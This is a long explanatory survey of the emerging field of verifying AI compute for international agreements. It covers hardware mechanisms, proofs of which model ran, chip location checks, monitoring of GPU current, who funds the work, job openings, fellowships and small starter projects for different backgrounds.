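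Another reason to start early is that demand for monitoring could come suddenly. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001, led to fairly quick international cooperation. The scenario in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) also begins after a warning shot. A crisis could change what governments want within weeks, but engineers need years to build a monitoring system and test it by attacking it, so negotiators would have to work with whatever already exists. Tools developed now might also never be used, which is a real risk for anyone who builds a career on them.

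### What the designers need to know

People who write these designs need enough technical knowledge to turn a treaty clause into quantities. Someone who proposes a cap of 10²⁴ operations should be able to work out that 1,000 hidden chips could exceed the cap in a month, and then ask whether anyone can find a site of that size. To answer that question, Koopmanschap and Barten needed chip sales, power figures and surveys of the cooling equipment on American commercial buildings, but very little advanced mathematics.

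Designers also have to know each tool's limits. They must recognize when two supposedly independent layers rely on the same chipmaker or the same guard, though they needn't be able to build a network tap or write a zero-knowledge proof themselves. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts to fill gaps in their technical knowledge. Harack's report has 27 authors, from institutions that include AI research groups, a nonproliferation center and a peace research institute.

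The political side requires equally specific knowledge. A designer should know how inspectors have settled disputed findings in the past, which sites a military will never open, and who in each government would have to approve a visit. Knowledge of Chinese institutions and the ability to read Chinese are particularly useful, because a proposal has to be acceptable to Beijing as well as Washington.

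## Who pays for the work and who employs people to do it

No international agreement yet funds the monitoring of AI data centers. The people who design the monitoring are paid by grants, universities, or companies that sell related products, such as confidential computing. Someone who can prove which model answered a customer can therefore work for several kinds of employer, but very few employers need tamper-evident enclosures designed for a treaty.

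### How many people do it

The best available head count comes from the AViD workshop, which more than 100 researchers and engineers attended, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, and the Center for AI Safety ran the one-day event in San Francisco on May 17, 2026, alongside IEEE S&P, a leading academic conference on computer security. The workshop was closed-door and followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. The organizers later put the talks on YouTube.

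The program of the *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* lists 11 speakers. Seven worked at universities: Worcester Polytechnic Institute, Birmingham, Harvard, Waterloo, MIT, Illinois and Cornell Tech. The other four came from Anthropic, RAND, the audit institute AVERI and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Academics were probably in the majority partly because many security researchers were already in town for the conference.

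Workshop attendance overstates the number of people who do this full time, because the organizers also invited auditors and funders, and a cryptographer might come for a day out of curiosity. But it also leaves some people out. None of the listed speakers came from a Chinese institution or from Nvidia, whose engineers run the largest location system for AI chips. Government staff with security clearances may not be free to say what they work on.

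Author lists give a second rough count. FlashProve has eight authors, the survey of hardware-enabled mechanisms by O'Gara and colleagues has ten, and Harack's treaty report has 27. Adding the 11 speakers makes 56 entries but at most 54 people, because Gabriel Kulp and Roy Rinberg each appear twice. Many of the others work mainly on something else.

A reasonable guess from these counts is that 50 to 150 people work mostly on verifying AI for governance, and that more contribute occasionally. The upper end allows for people who didn't go to San Francisco or can't discuss their work.

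### Grants from private donors

In the second half of 2024, three donors funded a round of grants solely for FlexHEG, the proposed second processor that would check an accelerator's work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) puts the total at $4.1 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute gave $1 million and the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson gave $0.4 million.

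Companies received about three quarters of the money. Amodo got $1.229 million, Earendil $1.342 million for two projects, and TamperSec $461,000. The University of Southern California got $512,000, Oregon State University $271,000, and Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the University of Massachusetts Amherst shared $233,000. Tallinn funded only the companies, and the Future of Life Institute funded only universities and nonprofits.

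These figures are recommendations that the donors had accepted. The fund warned that some grants might fall through if they proved too difficult to arrange, so the total paid may be lower. The round was also a small part of these donors' giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommendations across all the fund's causes, about eight times as much. Some of that was still pending, and some depended on other donors matching it.

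Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, followed with a call for proposals that closed on June 6, 2025. In its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, it expected to award between $2 million and $10 million in five areas:

- designs and prototypes, such as location checks and limits on how fast data can leave a device
- tamper-resistant enclosures that fit existing accelerators
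- attempts to break old and new security mechanisms
- a new organization to build FlexHEG
- workshops and conferences.

Applicants began with a statement of at most 300 words, which Longview suggested should take less than an hour to write. Longview accepted applications from individuals, universities, nonprofits and companies in any country, and offered to help promising applicants find collaborators. Proposals had to work with current hardware, specifically leading Nvidia GPUs. This requirement made sense for near-term results, but it steered researchers toward one company's products, and a treaty with China would have to cover Huawei's chips as well.

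The new FlexHEG organization could have received a first grant of $2 million to $10 million, with the goal of producing working devices within two to three years. The top of that range is a third of the $30 million that the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed for a similar program.

Longview hasn't published a list of awards from the call. It says it directed more than $50 million in 2025 and helped catalyze the field of hardware-enabled mechanisms, which suggests it did make grants. Its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organizations between December 2024 and September 2025, but Longview shares the report on those grants only with people considering donating more than $100,000. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the $2 million to $10 million reached researchers.

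Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has made the largest known grant in this area. It recommended $10,943,400 over two years for OpenMined's work on confidential model evaluations, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that provides much of its money. The grant is more than two and a half times the size of the whole FlexHEG round. Coefficient Giving also lists $615,000 for the University of Illinois to develop zero-knowledge proofs for AI audits. An earlier grant of $154,801 paid for the think tank Rethink Priorities to research hardware security features.

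Some of Coefficient Giving's broader grants also reach the field. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, where Robert Trager works, received $5.4 million, though only part of that can have gone to verification. Coefficient Giving's latest general call for proposals on AI governance closed on January 25, 2026, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request for Proposals*. The call covered the governance of computing power, according to Granted AI, a grant-listing site.

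Smaller sums are available to people with a specific idea. The Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, awards $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, usually in grants of $10,000 to more than $300,000. Its *Request for Proposals* on security technologies is open to individuals as well as organizations. The institute pays overhead of up to 10 percent of direct research costs, which some universities may find too low.

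After the AViD workshop, its organizers offered quick research grants with a deadline of June 8, three weeks later, but the public summary gave no amount. IFP offered a $10,000 honorarium for each winning proposal in a call that included AI verification, and promised to publish the winners and help them find money and a team. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, the honorarium pays for less than three weeks of work, so the main value of winning is the help finding money and a team.

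| Source of money | Purpose | Amount | What is public about payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, Future of Life Institute and Borgeson | FlexHEG research | $4.1 million | Recommended in 2024; some grants might not have gone ahead |
| Longview | Hardware-enabled mechanisms | $2–10 million expected | No list of awards |
| Coefficient Giving | OpenMined's confidential evaluations | $10.9 million over two years | Grant announced |
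| Coefficient Giving | Zero-knowledge audits at Illinois | $615,000 | Grant announced |
| AViD organizers | Quick research grants | Not stated | Deadline was June 8, 2026 |
| IFP | Proposals for new projects | $10,000 per winner | Honorarium, with help finding further money |

Grants specifically for verification, including the one to Rethink Priorities, total roughly $18 million to $26 million, depending on how much Longview awarded. At $200,000 per person-year, that would pay for 90 to 130 person-years, or 30 to 45 people for three years. This is fairly consistent with the estimate of 50 to 150 people, because universities, companies and governments also pay some of them.

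### Public money

The largest relevant public program has a different purpose. Britain's research agency ARIA is spending £49.8 million on tools that let AI agents deal with each other securely. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) includes a research area that covers tamper-resistant hardware, trustworthy sensor readings and physically unclonable functions. An engineer building a sealed current sensor could use all three.

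In its answers to applicants' questions, ARIA confirmed that hardware security was eligible, but it also said that *Scaling Trust* was "not an AI safety programme" and that proposals that focused too much on safety would be at a disadvantage. A team could probably get money for a tamper-resistant sensor that helps AI agents rely on a delivery record, but it would have a harder time if the only use it described for the sensor was verifying a treaty on training runs.

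ARIA's first call closed in March 2026, with contracts due by June 12. It offered about £2 million to £3 million for a research center in each of three areas, including physical security, and £100,000 to £300,000 for smaller projects. These sums are large for this field, but ARIA hasn't said how much it will spend on hardware.

ARIA now takes applications in three-month cycles. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists October 31, 2026, as the first cut-off, with answers due on November 30, and notes that ARIA may make no awards in a given cycle. ARIA prefers projects that spend more than half their budget in Britain. It can fund individuals without a host institution, which few public funders do.

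ARIA's staff have close links to cryptography and blockchains. The program's director, Alex Obadia, co-founded Flashbots, one of the companies at AViD. Its technical adviser, Nicola Greco, previously led cryptography research at Protocol Labs. Applicants from the blockchain industry will probably have reviewers who understand their work.

ARIA is also offering a total of £20 million to three to six teams for security software with machine-checked proofs. This money would pay for some of the skills that AI verification needs, though it isn't specifically for AI verification. A British program called LASR has looked for ways to sign and verify model weights and training data.

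The British government also has a more direct interest. Its science and technology department, AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre have set up a joint research program on protecting AI systems. In *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), they asked companies and universities how to prove that a cluster runs only approved software and weights, and how to make confidential computing more reliable. They said this was not a funding competition. They also asked who the likely customers for such products were, so the officials didn't yet know who would buy them.

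American public money is harder to find. Longview's call mentions DARPA only as a possible funder of later work on tamper resistance. The Chip Security Act would add years of studies at the Commerce Department if it passed.

### Jobs on offer

Organizations advertise few jobs in this field and rarely mention pay when they do. In May, the AViD organizers said Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND were looking for researchers and engineers to build prototypes. In October, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Field Specialist, AI Hardware Security and Verification* page listed one opening at Amodo, about four months old, and a new one at RAND.

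| Type of employer | Example and latest known role | Place | Pay stated | Main income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think tank | RAND: senior research lead for AI security | Five US cities or remote in the US | None | Sponsors, clients and grants |
| Nonprofit | OpenMined: no current opening known | – | – | Grants |
| Engineering company | Amodo: hardware security specialist; general applications | Sheffield or London | None | Client work and grants |
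| Startup | Lucid Computing: researchers and engineers | Not stated | None | Customers and investors |
| University | Sorbonne: postdoc on proofs of training | Paris | About $6,000 a month | Public money and grants |
| AI company | Anthropic: no current verification opening known | – | – | AI products and investors |
| Chipmaker | Nvidia: chief compliance officer and national security staff | Not stated | None | Chip sales |
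| Government | Joint UK research program: no current opening known | – | – | Taxes |

The Amodo specialist would turn scenarios of AI risk into engineering plans, deliver secure hardware and help build a team. That job and RAND's opening are both senior, but Amodo Design also takes general applications from less specialized candidates. Amodo offers 35 days of holiday, flexible hours and some remote work, but doesn't state a salary. In a community this small, employers probably fill some posts through personal contacts before advertising them, so the advertised jobs may make the field look more closed to beginners than it is.

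The Paris figure comes from the Manifund application of the researcher who plans to design zero-knowledge proofs of training. The researcher asked for about $8,000 a month, made up of $6,000 in wages, $1,500 in expenses and $500 in overhead. The grant was approved in 2026 for between four and 12 months. Wages for a full year at that rate would be $72,000. The researcher had already received about $60,000 for other work from a Coefficient Giving career-change program. One postdoc's request is weak evidence of what RAND or an AI company pays, so it makes sense to ask about salary early.

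### How income affects the work

An organization's funding sources affect what it can publish. Think tanks need policymakers to read their reports, so they publish a lot. RAND works for sponsors and clients as well as donors, and Kulp's survey with O'Gara carries the usual notice that its conclusions are the authors' own. Most of the FlexHEG grants were for general support, which lets the recipient decide how to spend the money. OpenMined's large grant was for a specific project, which gives its staff two years of security but less freedom to change direction if another problem matters more.

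University researchers are rewarded for papers, so they are better suited to finding flaws than to maintaining a product. Academics in the FlexHEG round received grants of $233,000 to $512,000. At $200,000 per person-year, the largest grant would pay one person for about two and a half years, which is enough to build a prototype but not a device that a factory could mass-produce.

Amodo's grants let it build prototypes that no client has ordered. Its 2024 grant would pay for about six person-years of work. If the grants stop, its other engineering projects give it some protection, and employees could perhaps move to those.

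Startups need customers soon, so they begin with claims that companies already want to prove. According to *Lucid Computing*, a page by the research fellowship program MATS, Lucid's clusters produce evidence of where a workload ran and which model it used. A hospital might pay for this to show that patient data stayed in the country. Lucid also contributes to Sovereignty Certificates, an open standard for proving which country a chip is in. This standard could also support export controls.

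However, a product that satisfies the hospital may be far from secure enough to stop a smuggler, which is the main risk of letting customers set the research agenda. Lucid reduces this risk by having its test site attacked and by inviting fellows to study what an attacker with physical access to a machine could do.

Companies may also struggle to keep their designs secret, because rival states will want to inspect any device they rely on. Longview strongly preferred open-source results, and ARIA requires open licenses for the software it pays for. For location checks, Longview said it would accept either an open-source version or a company that could offer the check as a service. A company can still earn money by installing and running a system whose design is public, but investors may be less willing to publish the part that competitors would most like to copy.

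AI companies can pay for verification out of their ordinary budgets if it helps their business. The AViD organizers singled out proof of which model is running as technically feasible and commercially useful, partly because it could expose an employee or intruder who had tampered with a model. Anthropic had publicly committed to a prototype by the time of the workshop and released FlashProve less than six months later.

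Still, a company will tend to start by proving the claims it wants to make, such as that customers got the advertised model, because that is good for sales. It has little reason to pay for proof that no undeclared training took place unless its competitors do the same, since that proof would mostly interest a rival or a regulator.

Chipmakers and governments publish the least. An engineer at Nvidia might improve the company's location check but not be able to write about it. Officials in Britain's joint program promised at most a short summary of the responses they received, without names.

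### Dependence on a few donors

A few people and foundations have great influence over this field. Coefficient Giving's grants make up between 45 and 66 percent of the roughly $18 million to $26 million counted above. Longview may not be a fully independent source of funding, since Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy* says Coefficient Giving is its main funder, with more than $21 million in grants. That figure comes from a machine-written summary and doesn't show whose money paid for the hardware call.

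Some people and organizations also have more than one role in the field. Aidan O'Gara, an AI program officer at Longview, is the first author of the field's survey, and his coauthors include James Petrie, who helped develop FlexHEG. Petrie works at the Future of Life Institute, one of the three donors in the FlexHEG round. Longview's logo appears beside those of the organizers on the AViD summary, and a Coefficient Giving employee spoke at the event. The Center for AI Safety, which co-hosted the event, had received a small grant in the FlexHEG round.

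Some overlap is hard to avoid with so few specialists, and a funder who understands attestation will probably choose better projects than one who doesn't. But a researcher who thinks the favored approach is mistaken may have nowhere else to apply. The 2024 round had a partial safeguard, because it favored projects that excited at least one of the four advisers over projects that all four merely liked. The advisers were still all tasked with advancing FlexHEG, so this couldn't protect a researcher who thought FlexHEG was the wrong idea.

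A donor can also change its priorities in less time than an engineer needs to change careers. Most of these grants last two years or less, while Petrie and Aarne expected chips with a built-in FlexHEG interlock to take at least 3.7 years to displace older ones. A project to develop such chips will therefore probably need new funding before it succeeds.

Private investment is the best evidence that the funding base is widening. Attestable has raised $20 million in early funding, about as much as all the earmarked grants combined. Anthropic paid for much of FlashProve, and MoonMath.ai built a rival system. But investors expect a return and could leave even faster than donors if customers don't appear.

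Legal requirements are also increasing demand for this work, but they may not create many jobs outside the chip industry. Nvidia built its own location software, and if the Chip Security Act lets exporters comply through audits and company statements, lawyers and auditors will get much of the work. Stricter rules from the Commerce Department would create more demand for people who can test location checks by attacking them.

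The worry about donors therefore applies to some jobs much more than others. If philanthropic money disappeared, work on proofs of inference, confidential computing and location checks would probably continue with commercial backing, though perhaps designed for weaker adversaries. Work on memory wipes, current sensors and enclosures that could withstand attack by a state would have serious trouble finding funding, and donors are most useful there, because the main demand for it would come from a treaty that doesn't exist.

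## What knowledge the work needs and how people enter it

The six lines of work share a purpose, but people prepare for them differently. A software engineer could join Lucid Computing to build attestation tools without knowing how arms inspectors work, and someone who drafts inspection rules for a treaty may never write firmware. Some of the six also take much longer to learn than others.

### What each line of work demands

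Job advertisements and the backgrounds of published authors suggest roughly the levels in the table below. *Basic* means someone can follow specialists and ask them sensible questions. *Working* means they can use the subject and notice mistakes in it. *Deep* means they have spent years in study or practice. The levels describe what a project's members need between them, since few people have everything in one row.

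| Line of work | Cryptography | Hardware security | Machine-learning systems | Electronics | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Working | Working | Basic | Basic | Deep |
| Trusted execution and chips that enforce rules | Working | Deep | Working | Working; deep for enclosures | Basic |
| Proving which model answered | Deep | Basic | Deep | None | Basic |
| Checking training runs | Working; deep for zero-knowledge proofs | Working | Deep | Basic | Basic |
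| Measuring from outside the chip | Basic | Working | Working | Deep | Basic |
| Designing treaty monitoring | Basic | Working | Working | Basic | Deep |

Proofs of inference require the most specialized knowledge. Solberg lists the main components of FlashProve: arithmetic in a finite number system, error-correcting codes, trees of hashes, zero-knowledge tests, a security proof in Lean, and programs in C++ and CUDA (Nvidia's system for programming GPUs). A good student could learn any one of these in a semester, but combining them safely is much harder. For example, Song has to show that anyone who can produce an acceptable proof must have the committed weights. Cryptographers do this by describing an algorithm that could recover the weights from the hashes a successful prover computes. They also have to show that an ordinary verifier learns nothing about the weights. A protocol with a mistake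 in either argument could still pass every test on honest proofs.

Tamper detection needs different expertise. TamperSec, one of the companies in the 2024 FlexHEG grant round, advertised for an electronic engineer to design sensor layers and networks of conductive traces, and an embedded systems engineer to write the firmware that monitors them. It asked for a bachelor's or master's degree and solid experience with circuit boards or microcontrollers, but treated knowledge of secure hardware as a bonus, so an engineer from another industry could apply without first retraining in security.

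Attestation jobs are closer to systems programming. In August 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed an opening at Lucid for a hardware engineer to write low-level attestation software, analyze the small programs that run on GPUs, and work with chipmakers on security designs.

Policy organizations tend to want people with broad experience. When RAND recruited several visiting AI security residents in May 2026, it listed useful experience such as defending against state-backed hackers, knowledge of GPUs and data centers, familiarity with AI software, and advising people without a technical background. Treaty design requires an even wider range of knowledge.

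### Reasoning about an opponent

All six lines of work require people to think about an opponent and to state exactly what the verifier has to trust. The fellowship program MATS looks for this in its systems-security track. Applicants need depth in at least one area, such as cryptography, operating systems, chips or finding software vulnerabilities. Machine learning experience is preferred but not required. MATS gives the most weight to the ability to reason about adversaries, side channels (unintended signals such as power use) and trust boundaries, which separate the parts of a system that a verifier relies on from the parts an opponent may control.

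In the current-probe experiment *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, for example, Kimpson assumes that the operator controls all the software on the GPU but can't touch the probe. A reader can tell from this assumption where the results stop applying. If an operator could reach the probe, the reported detection rates would no longer mean much.

Amodo expects its engineers to start even further back. According to Amodo Design's *Field Specialist*, a June 2026 job advertisement, a new technical lead would spend the first weeks learning to turn broad concerns about AI into engineering plans. Applied to a possible training ban, the method might go like this:

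1. Describe a bad scenario. Two states agree to stop training, and one secretly continues.
2. Find a point where somebody could intervene, and describe a better ending. Inspectors discover the training before it produces a new model.
3. Turn the intervention into a claim about AI systems. "These 10,000 chips did only inference last month."
4. State the engineering problem. Detect training on any group of 50 chips within an hour, without recording customers' conversations.
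5. Sketch how a solution would reach real use, including who would install it and who would pay.
6. Write a specification with numbers, such as the highest acceptable rate of false alarms.
7. Combine the sketch and the specification into a work plan, and build whatever it calls for, which could be a prototype, a paper or a company.

An engineer who starts at step 6 may build a very good sensor for a claim that nobody needs to check.

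### How much is enough

A cryptographer needs to know how people use AI accelerators, but not how to design them. Rounding can make a correctly run computation fail a check that it would pass in exact arithmetic, and a protocol that forces a server to process requests one at a time rather than in batches will be expensive to run even if its mathematics takes little computation. Fine-tuning a small language model on a rented GPU and measuring how long each step takes would teach much of this in a few weeks.

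The cryptographer should also know what export law would require an exporter to show. The Chip Security Act is about whether anyone has diverted a chip, so even a perfect proof of which model answered a query wouldn't help an exporter comply. Under the separate rules on remote access, the customer's identity may matter more than the chip's location.

A policy researcher should be able to check the numbers in a sales pitch, but doesn't have to write a proof or a driver. Suppose a company says that its monitor recognizes forbidden training with 99 percent accuracy, and a data center has 100,000 chips, 100 of which are doing forbidden work. If the monitor is right 99 percent of the time for both forbidden and permitted work, it flags 99 of those 100 chips and 999 of the others, so only about 9 percent of its alarms are correct. The researcher should also be able to convert a reply time into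 a distance and a cap on operations into chip-days, and should ask who holds the secret key and whether anyone has seriously tried to defeat the system.

People who build sensors need to know enough electronics to recognize when a pattern in the data isn't real. Kimpson's probe responds to signals of up to 30 megahertz, but the recorder took 199,808 readings a second, which can represent signals only up to about 100 kilohertz. Because there was no filter to remove faster signals, they show up in the recording as slower ones. A signal at 210 kilohertz, for example, would look like one at about 10 kilohertz, which a machine-learning specialist might mistake for a feature of the workload. The probe also can't measure a constant current and has no voltage channel, so it doesn't measure power.

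The entry requirements can be lower than these examples suggest. MATS's *Gabriel Kulp* describes a research group that works on physical signals from GPUs. Applicants must have trained or fine-tuned a language model, but a toy model built by following a guide counts. They must also know what voltage, current and transistors are, and have written a research paper, even if only for a class. Hardware experience is optional for people who learn quickly and can show exceptional ability in something else. Kulp can accept applicants with this background because the group already has a data-center GPU with the sensors attached, and its members can read the sensors from the same notebook that runs the model.

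### Four ways people got here

**From computer science to policy and then engineering.** Mauricio Baker has a bachelor's degree in mathematical and computational science and a master's in computer science, both from Stanford. He did contract work for OpenAI's policy research team and published his study of nuclear verification in 2023. After several years of policy work, including two at RAND, he began a doctorate in Oxford's engineering department, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mauricio Baker*. He remains a RAND fellow. His report on six layers of verification came out in July 2025, and he presented a proposal based on memory challenges at the AViD workshop in May 2026.

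Gabriel Kulp came to physical measurement from computer science, in which he has a master's degree. As a RAND fellow, he worked on hardware-enabled mechanisms and international verification. In 2025 he coauthored the field's survey of those mechanisms, and in September 2026 he coauthored the study showing that training can be recognized from a GPU's electrical current. He now runs Intelligence Security Laboratories, a nonprofit that develops security for the most sensitive AI data centers.

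**From physics through mentored research.** Naci Cankaya earned a master's in physics at RWTH Aachen University. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, he then studied AI hardware and its supply chains under Aaron Scher at SPAR, a program that matches newcomers with research mentors, and under Baker at MATS. He now works on verification at MIRI, where Scher also works. A mentored project lets an organization see how someone works before it has a job to offer. This route was still open in spring 2026, when SPAR listed a project with Robi Rahman of MIRI's governance team on measures that could help states trust each other.

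Founders can enter this field without starting out as specialists in AI chips. Kristian Rönn studied mathematics, philosophy and computer science, worked on catastrophic risks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and co-founded the startup Normative before co-founding Lucid Computing. His Lucid co-founder, Greg Kollmer, had helped develop a wireless sensor network for detecting landslides as a graduate engineering student at Columbia, according to MATS.

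A career can also move quickly once someone has a relevant result. Roy Rinberg moved from Harvard to Anthropic within six months of presenting his recomputation prototype. But these are all success stories, mostly from organizations that benefit from attracting applicants, and nobody publishes profiles of people who tried to enter the field and left.

### Fellowships, incubators and doctorates

The next large program with announced dates is MATS's summer 2027 round. This was the position on December 5, 2026:

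| Program | Best suited to | Terms | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Researchers in security, machine learning or policy | $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing, housing, meals and travel | Applications open December 17, 2026; program runs June 1 to August 20, 2027 |
| Hardware Assurance Programme, Cambridge | Engineers, researchers and technical students | Six days; £1,500 stipend plus travel, food and accommodation | 2026 deadline was June 7 |
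| Navigators Incubator | Experienced people who want to lead a project | Six months to two years; salary matching up to a cap | First deadline was June 16, 2026 |
| Heron AI Security Fellowship | Experienced security professionals | Four months, mostly remote | Latest known deadline was December 27, 2025 |

The first stage of a MATS application takes a few hours. It requires two written answers of about 200 to 600 words each, a 20-minute reasoning test and contact details for two references. Some tracks have extra questions. Systems security applicants who pass this stage then choose individual research groups, whose mentors may hold interviews or set work tests. For the cohort that begins in January 2027, offers came about two months after the September 6 deadline. Rejected applicants can reapply, and some get in only after several attempts.

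MATS's research groups, called streams, vary a lot. The MATS page *Mauricio Baker* describes his stream, which has no hard requirements and aims to publish a paper from each project. One of his suggestions was to model how a GPU's power use relates to the share of its computing capacity that an AI model uses. He later studied a similar question with Kimpson and Graham. Policy researchers can apply to a separate track, where MATS looks for rigorous reasoning and clear writing.

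MATS says that 75 percent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. That figure covers all its tracks, so it is weak evidence about verification jobs in particular. MATS also selects people who might well have found such work without it. The extension may help a newcomer more than the summer program, because it offers another 6 to 12 months of funding and MATS accepts over 80 percent of fellows into it.

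The Cambridge program is a much smaller commitment. CAISH, an AI safety group in the city, ran it in summer 2026 as a six-day hackathon for 20 people. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists tamper-evident enclosures, attestation and inference verification among the topics, with specialists from the Future of Life Institute, MIRI and industry on hand. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, participants could seek up to $10,000 for further work and pitch to funders and organizations that were hiring. Six days should be enough to find out whether the problems are interesting.

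Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator* is for more experienced people. Its first cohort focuses mainly on protecting AI companies and data centers, and "secure compute verification" is one of the problems it wants people to lead work on. Suitable backgrounds include national-security cybersecurity, research on the security of machine learning, and AI hardware or firmware. Participants spend most of their time developing a plan, ideally for a project that could grow to $10 million or more, but admission doesn't guarantee funding from Coefficient Giving. The program doesn't sponsor visas, but participants can work from their home countries.

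Someone with a more definite plan could look at Coefficient Giving's call for founders. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a range of $200,000 to $2 million for developing an idea over 9 to 18 months, and individuals can apply before they set up an organization. It also advises founders to talk to the people already working on a problem, because starting a new team inside an existing organization may be better than founding a new one. This advice seems especially useful in a field where two groups could easily spend a year building the same network tap.

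Heron Security, which lists openings in AI security, is a good place for cybersecurity professionals to look. Its fellowship puts them in small teams with expert advisers, according to Effective Altruism's *Heron AI Security Fellowship*. For people who need the policy background first, 80,000 Hours recommends BlueDot Impact's selective AI governance course, which takes six full days, or longer part-time. 80,000 Hours also warns that some US government jobs require citizenship and a security clearance, so foreign applicants may want to check the requirements before planning around one.

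A doctorate in hardware security takes much longer but provides training that short programs can't. One option is Worcester Polytechnic Institute, where Shahin Tajik works on detecting tampering. The University of Cambridge's TAMPER Laboratory studies the hardware side of computer security, including manufacturers' unjustified claims of tamper resistance. Applicants should ask possible supervisors whether they have access to accelerators, since much of this research uses simpler chips.

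### A small project for each background

A trial project is a much smaller commitment than a change of career. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work (2022)*, written when the field had few established routes in, recommended small projects and introductory courses as tests of fit. The following projects should each take a weekend to a few weeks.

**Cryptography.** Write a program that checks a large matrix multiplication without repeating it. To test whether *A × B = C*, choose a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compare

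*A(Br)* with *Cr*

If *C* is wrong, the two sides differ at least half the time, so 20 rounds would miss the error less than once in a million attempts. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, those rounds take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion to recompute *C*. A reader can then try the check with a GPU's 16-bit numbers, where honestly computed results will often fail the exact comparison. Choosing a tolerance that accepts those results but still catches real errors is a small version of the problem that researchers in proofs and recomputation face.

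In one machine learning project, the researcher rents a GPU and records its own readings of power, temperature and memory use once a second while it trains and runs several small models. The researcher then builds a classifier that distinguishes training from running, and tests it on a model and a day excluded from its training data. Such readings are only as trustworthy as the operator, so the second half of the project is a page on what a dishonest operator controls and which evidence would still be useful.

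One project for learning hardware security is to rent a machine with confidential computing, request an attestation report that includes a random number you supply, and check every certificate in the chain. The last step is to list each company, key and piece of software whose failure would make the report worthless, and a long list is a sign that the project went well.

A newcomer can try the electronics side of this work by measuring the supply current of a small low-voltage computer, such as a Raspberry Pi, while it is idle, playing video and running a tiny language model. They can then set an alarm threshold using one day's recordings and count the false alarms on another day. Someone who wants to know why the second day was different will probably enjoy this work.

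Someone interested in policy could take one duty from the Chip Security Act amendment and write two pages on how an exporter could show compliance. The analysis would cover what the evidence would cost, how often an honest company would fail the check and what should happen when it does. The writer could then ask an engineer and someone who knows export licensing to find mistakes. 80,000 Hours says that one substantive and widely read analysis can be enough to establish its author as a credible voice, so this project could also help with a job application.

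### The case for and against specializing

80,000 Hours argues that AI governance badly lacks people with technical skills and has far more open roles than qualified candidates. It also thinks many of these roles need less expertise than people assume. A bachelor's degree in computer science can be valuable in Washington if its holder can help engineers and officials understand each other.

80,000 Hours' separate career review, *AI hardware*, sounds more demanding. It says that the hardware expertise the field most needs comes only after some years of studying or working with hardware. The two pages are consistent if they describe different jobs. A recent graduate might explain an attestation report very well to a senator's staff, but shouldn't be relied on to design an enclosure that can withstand tampering by a state's laboratory.

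The claim about unfilled roles also covers much more than verification, including model testing and technical standards. Few jobs in verification itself are advertised. Experts and jobs can both be scarce if employers create a post only when they have both a grant and an exceptional candidate. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so its encouragement isn't independent of the field's largest funder. The advice may still be right, but a prospective specialist has reason to also ask people at Amodo, RAND or Lucid how many people they expect to hire.

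The field has grown, which is one reason to enter it. In 2022, one expert estimated that about 8 to 15 people worked full-time on technical AI governance focused on the largest risks. By mid-2023, 80,000 Hours knew of about 10 to 20 people working on compute governance, not counting forecasters. Verification alone is now the main work of perhaps 50 to 150 people. These counts use different definitions, but that probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

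Researchers told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that the need for hardware experts was strong, but that it was less clear whether this would still be true in five years, or whether the field needed many more experts or only a few. Much of the demand for treaty tools depends on political decisions. The work could also do harm, since limits on access to chips might raise international tensions or concentrate power, and someone could misuse a monitoring system.

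Timing is a strong argument against starting long training solely for this work. A doctorate begun in the fall of 2027 would probably end in 2031 or later, but in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China make their deal in 2029. If a deal comes that early, it will rely mostly on people who are already experts. 80,000 Hours is accordingly most enthusiastic about experienced hardware engineers who move into governance now.

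AI systems now do much of the engineering and proof-writing that a newcomer might have expected to do. Claude helped to build FlashProve. OpenAI advertises an engineering role, *Design Verification, Forward Deployed Engineering*, to deploy AI at semiconductor companies for design, verification and physical layout. Arm has recruited people to automate its hardware verification with tools including OpenAI's Codex. Learning to write routine GPU code or circuit tests by hand is therefore less worthwhile than it was a few years ago.

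Other parts of the job seem safer from automation for now. Somebody has to decide what a verifier may trust, check that a formal proof describes the system people will use, and cut open an enclosure or visit a data center. Each side of a treaty will also want its own experts, since a Chinese delegation is unlikely to accept an American model's assurance that an American device is safe. But these tasks may not need many people, and AI systems may take over more of the analysis. AI also helps newcomers, because a policy researcher can now build a working simulation that would once have needed a programmer.

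Most people would do well to specialize in something that other employers also want and apply it to verification. An embedded engineer or cryptographer can test the field with a short project and return to an ordinary job if the project goes badly. A student who would enjoy a hardware-security doctorate anyway has little reason to avoid one, but someone who wants it only to help with a treaty would spend several years preparing for an agreement that may come before they can contribute, or not at all.

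### Where else the skills are useful

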